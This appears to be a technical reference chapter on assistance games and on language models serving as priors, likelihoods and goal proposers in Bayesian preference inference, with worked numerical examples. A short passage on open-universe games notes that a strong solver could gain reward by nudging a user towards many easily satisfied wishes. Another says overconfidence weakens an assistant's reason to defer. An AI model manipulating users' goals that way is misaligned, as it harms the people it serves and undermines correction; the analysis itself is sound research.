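# Language models as priors and likelihoods in explicit preference inference

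## Assistance games and the places a language model can fill

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. People seldom spell out their wishes in full. Someone who says "Clear the old photos off my phone" may want the photos moved to cloud storage, only the duplicates deleted, or every old photo deleted, and an assistant that guesses wrong can do irreversible damage.

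One family of methods keeps an explicit list of things the person might want, with a probability for each. Each entry is a *candidate goal*, which can be a sentence, a set of numerical weights, a program or a user profile, and the full list is the *candidate set*. The *prior* is the probability of each candidate goal before the evidence is considered. The *likelihood* is the probability of an observed utterance, answer or action if a given candidate goal were the true one. The *belief* is the set of probabilities given the evidence so far. Since 2023, researchers have built such systems around large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The language model writes and scores text, while an *explicit layer* of ordinary code outside the model stores and updates the belief and chooses questions or actions.

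The theory behind this design comes from robotics and predates the language models that now sit inside it.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. It built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act, assumes that the actions are roughly optimal, and infers the reward that would make them so. The paper identified two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that adopts the inferred reward as its own would watch someone make coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who simply does a task is often a poor teacher of it.

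Their game has two players, a human and a robot (which may be a piece of software, and which is called the assistant from here on). It consists of:

- a set $S$ of world states;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ giving the probability of the next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, and a reward function $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
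- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the starting state and the parameter;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Each $\theta$ is a candidate goal. The game starts with a draw of the initial state $s_0$ and $\theta$ from the prior. Only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. They aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

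The definition does not require the human to teach or the assistant to learn. Both behaviours follow from the shared reward, as an example from the same paper shows. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and that the assistant starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A human who acts as if alone makes two staples. An assistant that expects such behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the assistant interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. The same action can therefore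 be evidence for different preferences, depending on how the human expects the assistant to interpret it.

The definition assumes that the human knows $\theta$ exactly, that $\theta$ never changes, and that $\Theta$ contains it. It also assumes that both players know the prior, so the human can work out what the assistant currently believes and act with that in mind. The optimal pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) is the best that two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this optimum doesn't account for the coordination problems a real assistant would face.

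Some of these assumptions may not hold for an assistant that talks to people. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object to the assumption that the user has a fixed goal from a known set. In their running example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for twelve, and rules out dairy only after a clarifying question. They replace the single $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow and shrink during the conversation, and define the reward as the number of active goals the assistant has satisfied. This brings the game closer to real dialogue, but exact inference in the enlarged game is intractable, and they claim neither optimality nor convergence for their own approximation. The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful, because a user has no practical way of knowing the probabilities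 that a language model supplies.

### From the game to a planning problem over beliefs

Solving the game means finding good policies for two players at once, when only one of them knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this problem reduces to one with a single decision-maker, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, so it plans using a probability distribution over that part, which here is the goal. Their proof also shows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal, so the assistant can discard the rest of the history.

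The reduced problem is still hard to solve. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The human's rule must specify an action for every possible $\theta$, so with five human actions and ten candidate goals, the coordinator has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, such rules to choose from at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human has full information to remove an exponential factor from the computation, and could then solve games with more goals and more actions. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe planning over beliefs as intractable at run time even with this improvement, and offer a fast exact solution only for a special class of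 games in which one human action can identify the goal.

Most working systems simplify the problem by fixing a model of how the human behaves under each candidate goal and treating the human as part of the environment. The designer then doesn't have to solve for the human's best policy. As Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, fixing the human model turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant, which approximate methods can handle. This approach depends on the model of the human being about right.

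That model supplies the likelihood, and Bayes' rule does the updating. Write $b_{t-1}(g)$ for the belief in candidate goal $g$ before the latest piece of evidence $e_t$, and $h_{t-1}$ for everything that came earlier. The new belief is

$$b_t(g) = \frac{P(e_t \mid g, h_{t-1})\; b_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e_t \mid g', h_{t-1})\; b_{t-1}(g')}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the likelihood of the evidence under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling includes only goals in the candidate set, so a goal missing from the set has probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so a remark that is equally improbable under every goal leaves the probabilities unchanged.

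A small example from Lazarski and Fisac shows how much the prior and the human model can together determine what a robot does. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape, while the side and the top are equally good for the second. Suppose the human wants the first shape, and the robot models the human as someone who ignores the robot and always picks a best move, at random if there are several. A block at the side then has likelihood 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second, so it raises a prior of $b$ on the first shape to $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is 0.3, the new belief is about 0.46, so the robot still favours the second shape and goes on to build it. The same happens for every prior below one third, and no move open to the human at that point can prevent it. With the same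 prior, a robot that models the human as choosing moves to be understood can avoid this mistake.

Researchers also hoped that an assistant uncertain about its goal would accept correction. If its only objective is the human's reward, and it does not know what that reward is, a human's attempt to stop it is evidence that its plan is bad. An assistant certain of its goal would not have this reason to stop.

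### Why the early systems stayed small

Assistance games were limited by human labour as well as by computation. Before an assistant can apply Bayes' rule, a designer has to list the candidate goals, assign them a prior, and specify how probable each possible human action is under each goal. A designer can do this in an afternoon for a robot that fetches one of four objects, but the list of possible goals behind a request like "help me with my shopping" has no obvious end.

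Ma and colleagues, who turned to language models, object that the standard game requires the designer to list the possible goals in advance. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, make a similar point about Bayesian methods for learning preferences, which assume that someone has already decided which features of the options matter to people. For example, an algorithm can learn how much weight a reader gives to science coverage only if a designer has already thought to include it as a feature.

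Language made the likelihood even harder to compute. A planner can compute how likely someone heading to the kitchen is to step left, but no comparable formula covers the many ways that person might ask for help. One could train a dedicated system on conversations from the task, but Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, consider the need to collect new data for every task the main drawback of earlier systems of that type.

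### What a language model supplies

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Two useful things follow. Drawing tokens one after another produces a sample of text, such as a plausible goal or a question. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence somebody has already written gives the probability of that sentence in its context $c$:

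$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

If the context describes a candidate goal or plan, the product of a text's token probabilities can serve as a likelihood. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, this way to score instructions that a human gives to a robot. They chose Curie, one of its smaller variants, because its probabilities seemed reasonably calibrated and they didn't need a model that wrote better. Instead of using token probabilities, many systems ask the model for a verdict, such as whether an answer fits a product description. The verdict is sampled text, which the explicit layer then treats as a number.

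With these outputs a language model can take up to five jobs in an assistance system:

1. Proposing goals: writing the entries of the candidate set.
2. Weighting them: saying how probable each entry is before the evidence at hand.
3. Scoring evidence: saying how probable an utterance, answer or action would be under each goal.
4. Suggesting questions: writing things the assistant could ask.
5. Choosing actions: deciding what to do, given the belief.

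Five systems show how the language model's role can vary. CLIPS, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, helps a partner through key-and-door puzzles and household chores. GOOD, by Ma and colleagues, tracks goals through open conversation about groceries, household robots and code. OPEN, by Handa and colleagues, learns which news articles a reader would prefer. BED-LLM, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), plays Twenty Questions and learns tastes in film. A system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues questions a shopper to find one product among ten.

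| System | Proposing goals | Weighting goals | Scoring evidence | Suggesting questions | Choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Designer's fixed list | Uniform | Language model for utterances, planner for physical actions | None | Planner that minimises expected cost |
| GOOD (Ma and colleagues) | Language model | Language model ranks sets of goals | Part of the same ranking | Language model | Language model |
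| OPEN (Handa and colleagues) | Language model names ten features; code samples weights on them | Language model's ranking of the features sets the spread of the weights | Fixed formula for choices between two options | Code picks the comparison, language model words it | Code predicts the preferred article |
| BED-LLM (Choudhury and colleagues) | Language model, followed by a filter | Uniform over the survivors | Language model's answer probabilities | Language model proposes, an information measure picks | In Twenty Questions, a rule: guess once a single candidate is left |
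| Web shopping (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) | Ten listed products | Uniform | Language model's 0-or-1 verdict | Language model proposes, an entropy rule picks | Rule: return a product still consistent with the answers |

As the weighting column shows, three of the five systems put equal weight on every goal, which is surprising because people often describe them as using a language model for its prior knowledge of what humans want. In CLIPS the designer supplies the list of goals and the prior is uniform, so the language model serves only as a likelihood. The same holds for the goals in the web-shopping system, although there the model also writes the questions. BED-LLM also uses uniform weights, but only over goals that the language model generated and that passed the filter, so some of the model's prior knowledge enters through the choice of goals. OPEN does take a prior from the model,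 but a limited one. A feature that the model ranks as important gets a wider range of possible weights, centred on zero, so the prior doesn't indicate whether the reader likes or dislikes it.

GOOD gives the language model the largest role. It uses the model to rank two sets of goals by how likely each is given the dialogue, and that one ranking covers both the prior (how common the goals are) and the likelihood (how well they explain what the user said). This is simple and can handle goals nobody foresaw, but it makes errors harder to trace, because someone who finds a bad ranking cannot tell whether the prior or the likelihood was wrong.

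The last column relates to the computational limit. Four of the five systems leave the final choice to simple code. CLIPS chooses actions as if all uncertainty about the goal would disappear after the current step, so it never asks questions. OPEN, BED-LLM and the shopping system choose each question based on what its answer would reveal, without planning the whole conversation. Language models have reduced how much designers have to write, but they have done far less to make planning over beliefs easier. These systems mostly avoid that difficulty by looking only one step ahead.

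### A worked example: the old photos

The request about the photos makes a convenient test case. The numbers below are this reference's own and come from none of the papers. A user says "Clear the old photos off my phone." The candidate set has three goals:

- A: move the old photos to the cloud;
- B: delete duplicates only;
- C: delete all the old photos.

The prior is 0.5 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C. The assistant can archive the photos, remove the duplicates, delete everything old, or do nothing. The payoff depends on which goal is true, and as in any assistance game, the user and the assistant receive the same payoff.

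| Action | If A is true (0.5) | If B is true (0.3) | If C is true (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the old photos | 10 | −5 | 2 |
| Remove duplicates | −5 | 10 | 3 |
| Delete all old photos | −100 | −40 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can also ask the user a question, which reduces the reward by 1 whatever the answer. Each goal has one correct action, which earns 10, but the rewards for wrong actions vary widely. Archiving when the user wanted deletion still earns 2, while deleting when the user wanted an archive loses 100.

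## Proposing candidate goals

The photo example started with three candidate goals already written. A working assistant has to produce its own. In GOOD, the system by Ma and colleagues that tracks goals through open conversation, a language model writes them. After each round, GOOD sends the model the transcript and the current candidate set and prompts it for a few new entries. Each entry is a list of up to eight goals, some vague and some specific, and may include wishes the person has hinted at but not stated. For someone baking a cake, one entry might describe a plain vanilla sponge for twelve and another a dairy-free chocolate cake.

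### What form a goal takes

A language model can write a goal as a sentence, such as "vanilla cake for twelve", and the user can read it and object. But ordinary code cannot check whether a shopping basket satisfies "light, and not too sweet", so the system needs another model call for that. Goals written as sentences can also overlap. Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one candidate is true, but "buy cake ingredients" and "vanilla cake for twelve" can both be true. And if the set contains four phrasings of one wish, that wish may get four shares of the probability.

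Feature weights avoid these problems. Code can compute the value of an option as a weighted sum of its features. OPEN, for example, describes a reader by weights on ten features of news articles, but it cannot represent a preference outside those ten features.

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2024) starts with preferences written as sentences and breaks them into parts. It compares what a user did with what an agent following the current list of preferences would have done, then prompts a language model to revise the list until it explains the difference, with at most three revisions per example. It then splits compound preferences. For example, "Write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes one preference for conditional phrasing and another for emojis. A language model rates how well each part fits several of the user's past examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts)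 to +2 (strongly confirms), and the system drops any part whose average falls below 0.25. Splitting lets the system remove a wrong guess while keeping the correct parts of the same preference. It can also describe more users with fewer entries, since ten yes-or-no parts can describe 1,024 different users.

In PREDICT's grid-world test, the parts are close to feature weights. Each is a like or dislike of a shape or colour, and an object earns +1 for every liked attribute and −1 for every disliked one. A standard path-finding program can therefore act on the inferred preferences directly. The full method outperformed imitation of the user's actions by 66.2% in the grid world, and an earlier preference-learning method by 41.0% in writing tasks, where GPT-4o simulated the users.

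Candidate goals can also be written as code. Planning programs read rules and goals in formal languages such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), where a goal is a condition on the state of the world, such as Alice holding the gold trophy. A planner can compute the most efficient route to such a goal and, from that, how likely a sensible person would be to take a given step. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to translate English descriptions of a game-show obstacle course into such code. A Bayesian program then inferred which of three trophies a contestant wanted. Over 18 scenarios, its probabilities correlated with average human ratings at 0.927, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5 when those models answered directly.

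One scenario shows where the difference came from. The silver trophy is three steps south of Alice, the bronze is five steps south, and Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE both favoured the bronze, since she had walked past the silver. Both language models favoured the silver, but they date from March 2023, so the gap is little evidence of what a current model would do unaided. NIPE also doesn't attempt the hardest part of open-ended inference, which is proposing the candidate goals. The scenario fixes the three trophies in advance, and the language model only translates the course, its rules and Alice's moves. Many everyday wishes would be hard to translate. One simulated user in GOOD's experiments (a language model told to answer as a person with a given goal) wants a cosy, nostalgic dinner that feels like it came from a mid-century kitchen, a wish that no planning language has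 an obvious way to express.

A paragraph-long profile can include such a wish among other details. Another of GOOD's simulated users is Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts, likes light cakes and loves a lemon drizzle. An assistant can use a profile like this to answer questions it hasn't yet asked the user. But as a candidate goal, the profile combines many claims. If Zoe's profile is right about everything except the allergy, a system that scores whole profiles has to reject all of it or accept a dangerous mistake. Ma and colleagues use profiles to instruct their simulated users and to score the results, but they keep GOOD's own candidates to short lists.

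### Open-universe assistance games

GOOD is an approximate method for what Ma and colleagues call an open-universe assistance game. They take the name from an earlier type of planning problem, in which the number of objects is unknown, and apply the same idea to goals.

The single fixed parameter $\theta$ of the standard game becomes a set

$$G_t = \{\theta_t^1, \dots, \theta_t^{n_t}\},$$

where both the contents and the number of entries $n_t$ can change at every step. The full state is the pair $(s_t, G_t)$. The two players, their actions and the discount factor stay as before. The transition rule now gives a probability for the next set of goals as well as for the next state of the world. Each goal $g$ picks out a set $S_g$ of world states that satisfy it, and the shared reward is the number of current goals that the world satisfies:

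$$r(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in S_g],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the cake example, $G_t$ gains "no dairy" after the clarifying question, and loses entries as the matching items go into the basket.

The definition covers two situations. A shopper may change her mind, so that $G_t$ itself changes. Or she may have wanted a dairy-free cake all along and the assistant has only now thought of it, in which case her true goals stay the same and only the assistant's list grows. If she changed her mind, her earlier remarks are out of date and should count for less. But if the assistant was slow, those remarks are still good evidence, and it should reread them with the new candidate in mind. GOOD passes the whole transcript to a language model and relies on it to tell the two cases apart, rather than modeling the difference itself.

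The reward is also crude. It gives "no nuts" from an allergic shopper the same weight as a favourite brand of butter, and splitting one goal into two doubles its value. The assistant's actions can also affect which goals the person has next, and the reward counts whatever goals she has at the time. An assistant that maximised the reward could therefore gain by nudging her towards many small, easily satisfied wishes. The standard game rules this out by keeping $\theta$ fixed. GOOD doesn't compute an optimal policy, so it has no direct incentive to nudge her this way, but a more powerful solver for the same game would.

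### How GOOD works

The candidate set starts with a single placeholder called "Baseline", which stands for any unlisted goal and always stays in the set.

1. **Propose.** A language model reads the transcript and the current entries and adds a few new ones.
2. **Remove.** A language model names entries that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. The code also drops entries that reach a loss score of five.
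3. **Compare.** If the last action was a conversation turn, the code samples 30% of all possible pairs of entries. For each pair, a language model picks the entry that better represents what the person wants, given the transcript. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. The model can also answer that both are equally likely, which earns each a win point, or equally unlikely, which earns each a loss point.
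4. **Score.** The code treats each entry as having an unknown true win rate and describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a success rate. With $\alpha$ equal to the win points plus one and $\beta$ equal to the loss points plus one,
$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$
5. **Act.** Entries with a mean of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02 count as certain. A language model chooses actions that serve them, or chooses to talk further about the uncertain ones.

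An entry passes with three wins and no losses, which give a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. After one loss, it needs eight wins. A simpler variant skips the scores and prompts the model to name the most likely entry.

The variance may not measure the assistant's uncertainty about the user, because it shrinks with every comparison, even if the user has said nothing new. An entry that wins three comparisons out of four has a variance of 0.019. If it wins thirty out of forty on the same transcript, the variance falls to 0.0023. Under Bayes' rule, rereading the same remark would change nothing, because the rule counts each piece of evidence once.

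The variance tracks how precisely the code has estimated the ranking model's verdicts. This is useful because a single verdict might be a fluke, and the variance threshold in effect sets a minimum number of comparisons. In tests on one simulated shopper, Ma and colleagues found that a tighter variance threshold raised accuracy. The threshold on the mean also offers some protection, because an entry that keeps losing half its comparisons will never reach 0.85, however many the code runs. The objection does, however, show a problem with how GOOD uses the variance later. The prompt that picks the next topic of conversation describes a larger variance as greater uncertainty about the goal, so running more comparisons can remove a reason to ask the user anything.

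Ties are also a problem, because an entry with five "equally likely" verdicts and no losses has a mean of 0.857 and a variance of 0.015, so it counts as certain. Archiving the photos and deleting them could both pass because the model rated them equally plausible. This can happen because win rates, unlike ordinary probabilities, don't have to add up to one. Win rates also depend on which other entries are in the set, so adding a few silly ones raises the win rate of every sensible one. Asking the model for probabilities directly is one alternative, but it has its own difficulties.

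### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, on a household robot in the AI2-THOR simulator, and on coding. The grocery and robot tests used ten user profiles each. The coding tests used ten profiles for writing Python functions from scratch and five GitHub issues to fix. GPT-4o-mini played the users, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The two baselines kept no list of goals; one gave the action-choosing model the full conversation, and the other gave it a summary.

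In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the finished task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This comparison favors GOOD, because it had seven configurations across its two variants and each baseline had only one, giving GOOD more chances to come out ahead.

Language models also did most of the scoring. To check their scores, Ma and colleagues had people rate some of the results from runs with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini.

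| Domain and method | Human raters | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, full conversation | 65% | 76% |
| Groceries, GOOD with win rates | 75% | 82% |
| Groceries, GOOD with simple prompt | 77% | 84% |
| Robot, full conversation | 44% | 29% |
| Robot, GOOD with win rates | 63% | 76% |
| Robot, GOOD with simple prompt | 62% | 48% |

The human ratings are the best evidence for GOOD, with gains of about 10 points on groceries and nearly 20 on the robot tasks. They are weaker evidence that the model judges are reliable. Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model scores of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot tasks, but the three averages in each domain give the same figures, so each correlation is based on only three data points. On the robot tasks, the model judge scored the two variants of GOOD 28 points apart, while people rated them almost the same.

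*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable result for an earlier version of the system. Human raters preferred it to a version that ranked goals by prompting, but they saw no significant improvement over giving the planner the whole conversation, in either groceries or robotics.

GOOD also scored far above the baselines on interpretability, but this follows from the scoring instructions. The judge had to rate how clearly each action followed from the system's stated goals and to treat missing goal reasoning as a failure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is by design. A fairer test would measure whether people can predict or correct the assistant better when they see its list of goals, but the paper leaves such studies to future work.

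The most informative result comes from a smaller test of ranking alone, on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a language model rephrased each of the five answer options four times, giving 20 candidates that always included the correct answer. Pairwise comparison picked a correct candidate every time, while prompting for the most likely candidate, or for a probability on each, succeeded on 56% to 63% of questions. In the other condition, a language model generated ten candidates from the question, which might not include the correct answer. The accuracy of pairwise comparison then fell to 33.3%, about the same as that of every other method, including a model that answered directly without candidates (36.7%).

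GOOD's elaborate scoring step helped a great deal when the model was given a list containing the right answer, but it had no measurable benefit when the model had to write the list itself, which looks more like ordinary use. Better ranking cannot recover an answer that is missing from the list, but poor proposals may not explain the whole drop. The test used quiz questions rather than requests from people, and many of them may be hard to answer without seeing the options. A shopper could also correct a bad guess, whereas the quiz provides no such feedback.

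### Correcting for how often the model proposes a goal

Even when the right goal is among the candidates, the way they were generated can distort its probability, because language models propose some goals far more often than others. The *proposal distribution*, written $Q(g)$, is the distribution from which the system draws candidate goals, and it may differ from the prior $P(g)$. For example, a model might propose cloud storage for old photos nearly every time because many web pages recommend it, even if a fair number of users want to delete them.

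*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a family of methods that corrects for this. It represents the belief by a collection of weighted samples and updates the weights as evidence arrives. A goal drawn from $Q$ receives the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(e_{1:t} \mid g)}{Q(g)},$$

where $e_{1:t}$ is all the evidence so far. Dividing by $Q(g)$ cancels the effect of frequent proposals. If the model proposes one goal four times as often as another, the sample contains about four times as many copies of it, and each copy gets a quarter of the weight it would otherwise have.

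In the photo example, the user then adds, "I need the space today." Someone who wants everything deleted is twice as likely to say this as someone who wants an archive (the numbers here are invented).

| | A: archive | B: duplicates | C: delete all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Proposal probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of the remark | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Belief, correct weights | 48% | 14% | 38% |
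| Belief, prior × likelihood without dividing | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Belief, likelihood alone | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Without the division, the popularity of archiving counts twice, once in the prior and once in the number of copies. Using the likelihood alone avoids the double counting but replaces the prior with how often the model proposes each goal. In both cases, the chance that the user wants deletion drops from more than one in three to one in ten or less.

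A system can skip the division if it merges duplicates and weights each distinct goal by prior times likelihood. Its belief over the goals on its list is then exact, and $Q$ affects only which goals are on the list. Many language-model systems work roughly like this. But merging duplicates is harder for sentences than for words or product codes. "Back up my photos", "move the pictures to the cloud" and "free up space without losing anything" may all express the same goal, which is counted three times if they aren't merged. GOOD relies on its removal prompt to catch repetition.

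Where the division is necessary, $Q(g)$ can be hard to compute. A language model may reason in several ways before writing the same goal, and the exact probability of the goal sums over all of them. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, met the same difficulty with a simpler proposer, which chose a starting point $\tau$ at random and then a goal that fits it. Their solution is to divide by $Q(g \mid \tau)$, the probability of the goal given the starting point actually used. This gives the right weight on average, because

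$$\sum_\tau Q(\tau \mid g)\,\frac{1}{Q(g \mid \tau)} = \sum_\tau \frac{Q(\tau)}{Q(g)} = \frac{1}{Q(g)}.$$

The first step is to apply Bayes' rule. In principle, the same method would work for a model that generates reasoning and then a goal, provided the system has access to the model's token probabilities.

### The Block Words study

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this approach on a guessing game called Block Words. A player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer tries to guess the word before the tower is complete. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words are possible. Candidate words are proposed by a small statistical model of which letters tend to follow others, not a modern language model. It completes the partial words already on the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest drawing such statistics from large language models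 in future work.

At each move, the program proposes new words and weights each one by how well a planner explains all the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing that word. It also reweights its earlier guesses, then resamples all the guesses down to a fixed number. If the tower reads "ink", the letter model may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P block, "pink" becomes unlikely because someone spelling it would have no reason to cover the P, which can't be inferred from letter statistics alone.

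Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran the program on 16 scenarios. They compared it with exact Bayesian inference over every possible word and with the letter model's unweighted proposals. They also recruited 100 people to play eight scenarios each. The samplers in this table track 20 candidates.

| Method | Seconds per move | Probability on the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, fast planner | 7.31 | 0.153 |
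| Exact inference, thorough planner | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Weighted proposals, fast planner | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Weighted proposals, thorough planner | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Proposals without weighting | 0.001 | 0.147 |

The weighted sampler was about 17 times as fast as exact inference and put slightly more probability on the true word. The sampler is meant to approximate exact inference, so this higher probability is an approximation error. It probably arises because a short list of candidates concentrates probability on common words, which were usually correct.

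Weighting helped most when the proposals were poor. Without weighting, a cruder proposer that completed a random tower assigned only about 7% probability to the true word. Weighting raised this to about 12% with two candidates and 16% with five. The sampler also matched people's guesses better than exact inference did, with an overlap of up to 0.35 compared with 0.31. The overlap between two groups of people was 0.44.

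A goal with a low prior can recover quickly once the evidence favours it, but only if it has been proposed. A sampler can therefore miss a goal that is rare under the proposal distribution. In one scenario, the true word was "chump", but the blocks first suggested "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a sizeable probability at the tenth move, despite its low prior. The sampler with two candidates mostly missed it until the twelfth and last move, as did most people.

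### When the true goal is missing

An unlisted goal has probability zero, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. Even if they all explain the evidence badly, the one that explains it best can still end up with a probability close to 100%.

Suppose the photo user actually wants the photos copied to a laptop and then deleted from the phone, a goal that isn't on the list. Asked whether to go ahead, the user answers, "Once they're on my laptop." Say this answer has probability 0.001 under A (archive), 0.00002 under B (duplicates) and 0.00001 under C (delete all). With the original priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of A rises to 98%. The assistant is now almost sure of a goal that the user doesn't have, which also weakens its reason to defer to the user. This mismatch between the assistant's model and the world is called *misspecification*. The answer's total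 probability under all three goals was only about 0.0005, which was a warning sign, but Bayes' rule uses that total only to rescale the results, and the system usually discards it afterward.

**New proposals.** Both GOOD and the Block Words sampler propose new goals as evidence arrives. The answer about the laptop makes the missing goal much easier to guess than the original request did. To compare each new word fairly with the existing candidates, the Block Words program scores it against every move since the start. The computation can grow with the square of the number of moves, although reusing earlier calculations brings it much closer to linear. New proposals don't help with a goal that the model never generates, and the same model may miss the same goal when asked again. Filters such as the one in BED-LLM don't help either, since they only remove candidates.

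The earlier version of GOOD gave a "none of these" entry its own likelihood. Ma and colleagues prompted a language model to role-play a person with no stated goal, and measured how probable the user's words were under that prompt. If the words were more probable under this "Unspecified Goal" than under every listed goal, the system generated new candidates and scored the list again. It held off acting only if the "Unspecified Goal" still scored highest. In their example, the list contains cocoa and noodles, but the user asks for something refreshing.

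In the photo example, "none of these" could get a prior of 0.1, with the other priors scaled down to make room. If a user with no stated goal would give the laptop answer with probability 0.005, "none of these" gets 52% and archiving 47%, so the system looks for new goals. If that probability is 0.002, "none of these" gets only 30% and archiving 68%, so the system doesn't look. The search therefore depends on a number that nobody knows how to set well. A general-purpose speaker also makes small talk probable, so a remark such as "Thanks, that's great" might trigger the search needlessly.

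Ma and colleagues tested the entry on multiple-choice questions with 20 listed candidates. Adding it lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2% with a small Llama 3 model, and from 88.3% to 86.4% with a larger one. These results show that the entry rarely causes errors when the right answer is listed, but not whether it wins when the right answer is missing, which is its purpose. The newer GOOD proposes goals every round without waiting for a trigger, and keeps its "Baseline" entry in the comparisons.

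**Detecting a poor fit.** For physical actions there is a more principled test. Planners often assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, V_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\lambda\, V_g(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $V_g(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $g$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ measures how consistently the person picks good actions. When $\lambda$ is zero, the person chooses at random. A system can infer $\lambda$ together with the goal. A high $\lambda$ fits well if some listed goal explains the behaviour, but if none does, the best-fitting $\lambda$ is close to zero and the person appears to act at random.

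For example, if a person makes ten moves with four options each time, random choice gives the sequence a probability of $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. If the best listed goal gives each observed move a probability of 0.1, the sequence has a probability of one in ten billion under that goal. The sequence is about 9,500 times more probable under random choice, which is a good reason for the system to stop relying on its list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for robots.

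However, a low $\lambda$ can mean either that a clumsy or distracted person wants something on the list or that a competent person wants something else. More observation helps in the first case, and new candidates help in the second. The test is also harder to apply to speech. Almost any particular sentence is extremely improbable, especially a long one, so a low probability means little without something to compare it with. The "Unspecified Goal" is one attempt to provide that comparison.

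None of these tests can detect a missing goal that predicts the same behaviour as a listed one. Suppose the photo user wants everything archived except a few private pictures, but hasn't thought to mention them. Every remark so far fits goal A. The difference appears only when the private pictures reach the cloud, unless the assistant happens to propose that exception and ask about it first.

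## Assigning prior probabilities to candidate goals

Every goal in the candidate set needs a prior probability. In the photo example, these priors were assumed. A language model can supply them in several ways, which often give different values.

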